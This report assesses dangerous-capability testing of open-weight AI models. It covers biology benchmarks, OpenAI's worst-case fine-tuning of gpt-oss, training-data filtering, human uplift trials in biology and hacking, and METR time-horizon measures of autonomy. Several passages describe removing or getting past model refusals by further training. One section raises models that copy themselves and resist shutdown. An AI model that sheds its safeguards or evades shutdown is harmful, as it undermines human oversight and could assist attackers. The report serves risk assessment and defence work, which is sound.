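*AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (Intelligibberish, 2026) describes LAB-Bench and WMDP as largely saturated, meaning that frontier models are approaching perfect scores. Scores on a saturated test can't distinguish a model that is slightly useful to an attacker from one that is very useful.

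In Reflection AI's results on the chemistry part of WMDP, the open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. The testers had the models choose an answer letter without reasoning first, which probably lowers the scores of models trained to reason at length. The results may therefore reflect the test method more than the models' knowledge of chemistry.

Models have more room to improve their scores on VCT, but further gains can't raise their rank among experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and later GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the test. SecureBio now publishes all of its scores on a dashboard, partly to detect when its tests saturate.

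VCT is also an imprecise measure of lag in months because frontier scores have risen slowly. The best score on the full test rose from o3's 43.8% in spring 2025 to GPT-5.5's 52.0% a year later, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, GLM-5.2's six-question lead over Kimi K3 on the text-only part would equal almost nine months of progress. That estimate is clearly wrong, since Kimi K3 is the newer model and did better on MBCT and WCB. A difference of a few questions can produce an estimated lag anywhere from zero to most of a year.

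A more basic objection is that no written test includes hands-on work. SecureBio defends VCT on the grounds that tacit knowledge can be at least partly put into words and tested. A worker can explain a judgement about why a culture died, but it is harder to put into words manual skill or the ability to notice, unprompted, that something looks wrong. If amateurs are held back mainly by not knowing what to try next, open-weight models that outscore virologists have already removed much of that obstacle. But if the main difficulty is carrying out each step reliably, the same scores are a poor measure of the danger. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe their team's shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful abilities, a question that laboratory trials with novices address more directly than written tests.

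Long conversations with experts can reveal abilities and errors that a question set misses. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread a published paper and kept defending its reading until the scientist pointed out the mistake. An expert could benefit from the proposals and correct the mistake, but a novice might not notice it. SecureBio's remaining concern was therefore that the model could help people who are already experts with sophisticated planning.

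Developers draw different conclusions from scores like these. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Opus 4 two months earlier. Reflection AI instead rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, which it gives to models that add no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on HPCT, nearly double the expert reference, but this did not raise its risk rating because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had scored almost the same.

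That reasoning depends on good measurements of the models already released, and those measurements have gaps. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no test of dangerous biological ability, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute covered only cyber capabilities. Reflection AI's comparison leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on general ability.

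## Developers' worst-case tests before releasing weights

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology. That copy scored above 20%, the company's rough estimate of an expert's score. Only the second result shows what a determined user could get from the published weights.

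Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to consider what other people could turn the model into, because it can't withdraw the weights afterwards. It also has to allow for people retraining the model years later with better methods.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Meta's Llama 3 illustrates the problem with this method. According to Transformer's November 2024 commentary *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, Meta's researchers found that Llama 3 could automate moderately persuasive phishing conversations and complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time, but they expected anyone who deployed the model to add guardrails. An attacker has no reason to add them, and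 Meta's own safety layer was an optional download.

### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another for hacking.

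OpenAI compared the biology version with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, because refusals would have made o3 look weaker than it was.

| Biology test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
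| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on creating a threat | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio also ran its four biology tests on the models. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. OpenAI's own biology tests therefore support the paper's main finding, that the tuned model stayed below o3, better than SecureBio's tests do.

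OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so the release decision didn't depend on that difference. It depended more on how far below the threshold o3 was. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, 19 days before it published gpt-oss. The study used o3 as its comparison for closed models, so the results don't show how large the gap was between the tuned gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent.

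The hacking version improved much less. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways of raising the score, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They considered this many attempts feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but a deterrent for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

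On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. This is good evidence that none of them could run a whole attack, but it doesn't show which model is closest to doing so.

Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already had extensive training in working with tools, so a little more practice on hacking tasks was unlikely to fix this. A year later, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, which more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score. Z.ai, a large developer, probably put far more into that training than OpenAI put into its test. But GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another well-resourced group could have tried the same thing. One team's extra training added little to gpt-oss, which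 is weak evidence about other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and their hacking practice included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

### Judging a release by what is already available

The main argument for publishing gpt-oss was that people could already download comparable models. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

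The comparison was, if anything, biased against that conclusion. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but not its rivals, so the study understates how capable someone could make DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2. The main exception to the conclusion is the test on unpublished protocols, where even gpt-oss without the extra training did significantly better than the other three models. Experts wrote those questions from procedures they had carried out themselves and that could not be found online, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its lead.

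If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents very little harm. This reasoning is sound for a single release decision but works badly as a general rule, because each release adds to what is already available when the next developer decides.

Suppose every developer is willing to release a model that scores up to four points above the best existing open-weight model, which is about gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. If a dangerous level of ability lies 20 points above today's best open-weight model, five releases would be enough to reach it, and each developer could truthfully report that its model added little.

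Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk, in case a series of open-weight releases gradually reaches the High or Critical level without any single release making a clear jump. They also expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

An absolute limit would stop the series, but the first developer to adopt it would give up a release while its rivals carried on, and the public would be no safer if the rivals' models were just as capable. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) describes how one developer's apparent carelessness strengthens the case for others to cut corners, since the dangerous models will exist anyway. The added-risk argument thus depends on whether the other releases would happen regardless. It is more convincing from a small developer that few rivals watch than from one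 whose releases set the pace for others.

Similar arguments have become common. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk by comparing it with other open-weight models. Moonshot's limit on hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro refers to the existing frontier, including closed models. That standard is more permissive because the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones.

### Meta's assessments

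Meta used a comparison of this kind for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it published in August 2026. Meta explains in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer is too weak to count as frontier AI under its safety framework, but that it assessed the model anyway as a precaution. It rated the risk as moderate or lower in all three areas it considers: chemical and biological weapons, cyber, and loss of control.

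Only the first rating came from testing Glimmer itself. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of the card, gives the scores:

| Model | VCT | HPCT | MBCT | ProtocolQA | WMDP, biology | WMDP, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 37.0% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 86.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 43.5% | 54.0% | 50.6% | 75.8% | 85.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 33.7% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 69.1% | 84.8% | 74.8% |
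| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 59.6% | 58.9% | 81.9% | 89.1% | 84.2% |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly in line with models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight models, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. The table supports this. Gemma beat Glimmer on four of the six tests, and Kimi K3 beat it on all six, though by less than two points on ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory protocols. Meta's scores for Kimi K3 are within three points of Reflection AI's on MBCT, HPCT and VCT, so the testing seems reliable.

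Comparing models of the same size makes sense because size determines who can run a model privately. Compressed, Glimmer takes up less than 20 gigabytes and fits on a high-end home graphics card, whereas Kimi K3 needs expensive servers. A small model could increase risk without setting any record if it brought an ability within reach of people who can't rent a server unnoticed, but Gemma had already brought abilities at about this level within their reach. All three small models also scored above the expert references that Reflection AI gives for MBCT, HPCT and VCT, so a home computer can now hold a model that beats specialists on these written tests. Assessing only added risk gives no reason to object to this.

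Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from the fact that it is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a closed model with the same ratings. That inference is less reliable if Muse Spark's ratings depend on safeguards around the model rather than on its abilities. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta judged the risk acceptable for deployment inside its Meta AI service, with safeguards in place. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta rates the next version as high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. For published weights, the rating before safeguards is the relevant one, because the person who downloads the model decides which safeguards to keep.

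The Glimmer card also doesn't describe any test of a deliberately retrained version like the one OpenAI built. Unless Meta corrected for refusals, they could have lowered Glimmer's biology scores, as gpt-oss's refusals lowered its scores on the long-form questions. In Reflection AI's tests, Glimmer refused more high-risk biology requests than any of the other 12 models.

In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and that it met the company's release criteria. Extra safety training makes misuse less convenient, but it barely changes the worst case if users can train it away. Meta has kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands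 its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not publishing the company's most advanced technology. Keeping the strongest model closed helps even when the tests are poor, because it gives the developer time to learn what the model can do.

### Z.ai's two-week delay and DeepSeek's silence

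Z.ai had more reason than Meta to worry about hacking. It writes in GLM-5.3's model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. On ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 39. Z.ai's description of the ability as emergent is only partly right. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend such a large gain in building exploits.

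The two-week delay for safety work gave defenders a short head start, and Z.ai's models seem to have been useful to them. According to Axios, Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

The delay was a much weaker worst-case test. Z.ai announced in advance how long it would last, so the evaluation was apparently never likely to stop the release. The model card includes benchmark scores but no results from the two weeks of safety work and no biology tests. If the work was meant to strengthen refusals, it didn't achieve much, since Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's refusals easily.

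The delay also seems to have applied only to the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while those of GLM-5.3 were still due. Flash built the $20 Chrome exploit, so anyone who wanted to use Z.ai's new hacking ability without supervision may not have had to wait two weeks.

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it claimed that the model was only slightly behind the best American ones. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and he thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But he objected that if a developer doesn't test, or doesn't publish its tests, outsiders can't know when one of its models does become dangerous. Government institutes can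 test a model after release, as CAISI did with three earlier DeepSeek models, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release it.

Moonshot let government institutes test Kimi K3 before its release. Moonshot itself compared K3.1 Pro with and without the data filter. The comparison shows what the filter removed, but not how much of that further training would restore.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

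A user can't get dangerous knowledge from a model that never learned it just by making the model more cooperative. Filtering the training data is therefore one of the few safeguards that could still work after the weights are released. How well it works depends on how thoroughly the developer filters and how easily the model can later learn the filtered material.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and also roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose training data was not reduced in this way. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so it evidently still learned most of the biology despite the halving. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison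 could miss a small effect.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text about dual-use biology from some models' training data. The filtered models knew much less about the topics used as a proxy for biological threats, but did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on dual-use biology text as models with safeguards added after training did. This makes filtering much more durable than refusals, which a user can easily remove.

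The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious gap because OpenAI attributed most of the biology gains in its worst-case version of gpt-oss to removing refusals and to web browsing. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it finds online, so it would help most with knowledge that is hard to find or that a novice wouldn't know to look for.

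Filtering worked less well in an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that the model kept some hazardous ability even though its developers had filtered out hazardous data, and that a little further training restored much of the rest. Such a model probably learns general patterns from the remaining data that also apply to the filtered-out data. Isolated facts are harder to reconstruct this way, which could explain why filtering held up better in the language models. Hacking may be closer to the genetic case, since Moonshot's filter removed so little of K3.1 Pro's gain.

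It is also unclear whether the *Deep Ignorance* result applies to the largest open-weight models, which have more than a hundred times as many parameters and might work out missing facts from general science. Testing this would mean trying to teach the missing knowledge to a large filtered model before releasing its weights. Wallace and colleagues didn't do that with gpt-oss, and they list this omission among the reasons their study could have underestimated the worst case.

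## Trials that measure help given to people

Uplift trials measure whether people can act on the knowledge a model shows on written tests. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model on the same safe substitute for a dangerous task, such as growing a harmless virus or attacking a practice network. The group without a model usually keeps ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have it. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar apart from access to the model, so a large difference in results can be attributed to the model.

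Researchers express uplift in several ways. If 10% of people succeed without a model and 15% succeed with one, the difference is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. The odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of success divided by its chance of failure, is 1.59.

A trial resembles real misuse more closely than a written test does. In a written test, an expert has chosen the right question and phrased it in technical terms. In a trial, a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the steps by hand. Trials therefore measure the model and its user together, and a poor result can come from either.

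These trials are also slow. The largest laboratory trial took a team of four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last laboratory session, when newer models had already overtaken the ones tested. The researcher considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the written test LAB-Bench cost a comparable $2.9 million.

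### The 2024 trials

The first trials mostly asked people to write plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American think tank RAND, compared biological attack plans that teams wrote with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable they were. Walsh (2024) reports that the study had only 15 groups of three, and warns against treating it or OpenAI's study from the same month as conclusive.

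OpenAI's study tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, according to VentureBeat. The tasks covered the steps from choosing an agent to releasing it. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes this as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

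Unlike the other trials in this section, Meta's studies of Llama 3, published in July 2024, tested an open-weight model. In the cyber study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted one challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. The order of the challenges should, if anything, have favoured the model, because people usually improve with practice. In a separate study, pairs of people spent six hours planning a biological or chemical attack, and Llama 3 again gave no significant uplift. These results are useful for assessing Llama 3, but current open-weight models are far more capable.

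Small trials have still influenced safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that Anthropic's own trials of AI help with acquiring bioweapons contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Novices in a real laboratory

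*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers.

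Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence for making a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

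| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row is the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. It provides no evidence that models helped, but only nine people succeeded, four with models and five without. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%.

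Hong and colleagues calculate a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet-only group finished, that interval corresponds to a completion rate between 1.6% and 17% for novices who had the models. The models could have made novices much less likely to finish, made no difference, or more than doubled their chances.

The trial was too small because the researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

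After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. For the core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32. This analysis uses more of the data, but it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. People with AI access also completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

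The trial did rule out the large effect that many specialists had expected. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report a median forecast that 27% of the group with models would finish. At that rate, about 21 of the group's 77 participants would have finished, and a result as low as the actual four would have been practically impossible. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

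### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

In the DNA task, the models also often named the wrong sequences and reagents, so their users were no more likely than the internet group to order the right materials, though they ordered sooner. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and similarly concluded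 that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In the example they highlight, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better models will give better advice, but they won't improve a novice's manual skill. Suppose a novice gets correct advice 40% of the time and can carry it out 15% of the time, for an overall success rate of 6%. Perfect advice would raise that rate only to 15%.

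The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and would probably learn to use the models better than the participants did with four hours of training.

Britain's AISI has reported more uplift. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only internet access to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. This need not conflict with Hong and colleagues' results, because writing a workable protocol is an earlier step than carrying it out. AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but Transformer gives no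 success rate for a comparison group, so the uplift on those tasks is unknown.

### Biology on a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured much larger gains on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, using either several models or only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Novices with models beat the expert average on both tests.

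The headline claim that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This gain is measured per question, so it isn't directly comparable with the result of a trial that counts people who completed three difficult tasks. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. A further 47 people with programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each.

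Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. On routine molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Novices didn't know when to trust the models, which suggests that a trial can find less uplift than a more experienced user would get from the same model.

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper that describes the method, and suspect that this left the models with little to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that uplift depends on what else a person can read.

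### Hacking trials and how quickly they dated

AISI commissioned a similar trial for hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues worked with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Each of three challenges was a chain of steps ending in a complete attack. The differences in completion between the two groups were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

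On the easiest chain, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. OpenAI's GPT-4 study found the larger gain among experts. Neither pattern is firm, so it's unclear which group benefits most.

Refusals probably reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed wouldn't lose time to them.

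In April 2026, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The user needed no hacking knowledge. In the earlier trial, people had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots from August 2025 and had to carry out the advice themselves.

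That follow-up had no control group, but this mattered little because people without AI had almost never finished the harder challenges. January's null result was therefore a poor guide to what novices could do by April. Much of the change came from letting the model act instead of advise. An open-weight model could probably do the same by June, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate hacking tasks. But GLM-5.2 was weaker on long attacks, so it might not have solved all of RAND's challenges.

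### Applying the 2025 results to newer open-weight models

Of these trials, only Meta's 2024 studies measure an open-weight model. Hong and Aguirre and their colleagues name only closed models. Zhang and colleagues also name only closed models, although their participants could use a range of others.

The laboratory result applies best to open-weight models of about the same ability. OpenAI released gpt-oss while the trial was running, and its retrained copy scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. That copy probably would not have enabled many more novices to finish the core tasks than o3 and Opus 4 did.

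Models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 score higher on written biology tests, but this is much weaker evidence of danger than it looks. The models in the 2025 trial included o3, which already outscored most virologists on such a test, yet they didn't produce the expected gain in the laboratory. A few more points on the same kind of test can't show that these models would produce it.

The 2025 result also does not show that these newer models are harmless. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate even with the older models, and some of the mistakes that held participants back were factual errors that a better model might not make. The trial also tested only novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

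Forecasters who saw the 2025 result expected a modest change if Active Site repeated the trial. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The group's forecasts for the first trial were far too high, and these could be too low. If a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

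A trial could test an open-weight model directly by randomly assigning people to different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design on a harmless programming task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. A similar trial comparing GLM-5.2 and o3 on laboratory work would show whether the higher test scores mean more practical help.

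In its account of the laboratory trial, METR proposes running such studies about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, so for an open-weight model the trial would have to finish before the developer publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, while Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

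## Tests of autonomy and self-replication

An autonomy test measures how much a model can do by itself after a person has set the goal, whereas an uplift trial measures a person and a model together. Evaluators mainly test whether the model can finish long software and research tasks, acquire resources such as money and rented computers, and copy itself to new machines. A model with all three abilities might keep running after its operator tried to shut it down. Skill at long research tasks is also a concern because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

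### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR measures the first ability with the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and takes the time horizon from the point where the curve falls to 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

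METR's results put open-weight models six to nine months behind the closed models nearest to them in ability:

| Open-weight model | Result | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Similar autonomy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version), June 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 minutes | OpenAI's o1, 40 minutes, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about the same, February 2025 | 9 months |

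The figure for o1 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and *How far behind are open models* compares Kimi K2 Thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also tested DeepSeek R1, a newer model trained to reason at length. It was only marginally better than V3, and on AI research tasks it performed similarly to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eight months before R1.

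These lags are rough. The horizons of the best models have recently doubled about every four months, so a factor-of-two error in one horizon changes the lag by about four months. METR also measured gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking on an older set of tasks, which it replaced in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and none of the 14 was Chinese. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes with a 2026 model's horizon would therefore exaggerate the gap.

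In *louismegatron's Shortform*, a forum user argues that Chinese open-weight models can perform about as well as the best Western ones on METR's tasks if they run twice, and still cost less. Published figures for Kimi K2 Thinking's 80% horizon are 12 and 15 minutes. On METR's curves, either figure implies that the model would complete about a fifth of the tasks that take a person four hours. The same calculation gives 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same month. If the tries were independent, Kimi K2 Thinking would need three to match that rate.

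Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise GPT-5's overall success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent.

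### The measurement ceiling

METR can locate a model's time horizon only if some tasks are too hard for it. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Human baselines are also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its newer set. Estimates have also become more sensitive to statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

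Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements that include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check but did worse on tasks that it can't. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models' work "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

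Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's charts imply. If he is right, METR's time horizons overstate what any model could do unsupervised. The measured lag between open-weight and closed models would still be accurate if the overstatement were the same for both, but it would be too short if open-weight developers had concentrated their training more heavily on checkable tasks than closed developers did.

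METR has few figures for open-weight models, even though many of them are probably still below the ceiling. In mid-August 2026, the most recent open-weight model in METR's list of updates was Kimi K2 Thinking, added nine months earlier. METR has limited capacity, spends at least one to two weeks on each model, and gives priority to measurements that inform assessments of autonomy risk. Testing an open-weight model also means finding a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because the tasks are private. Testing frontier models first is reasonable for spotting new dangers, but it doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag behind them.

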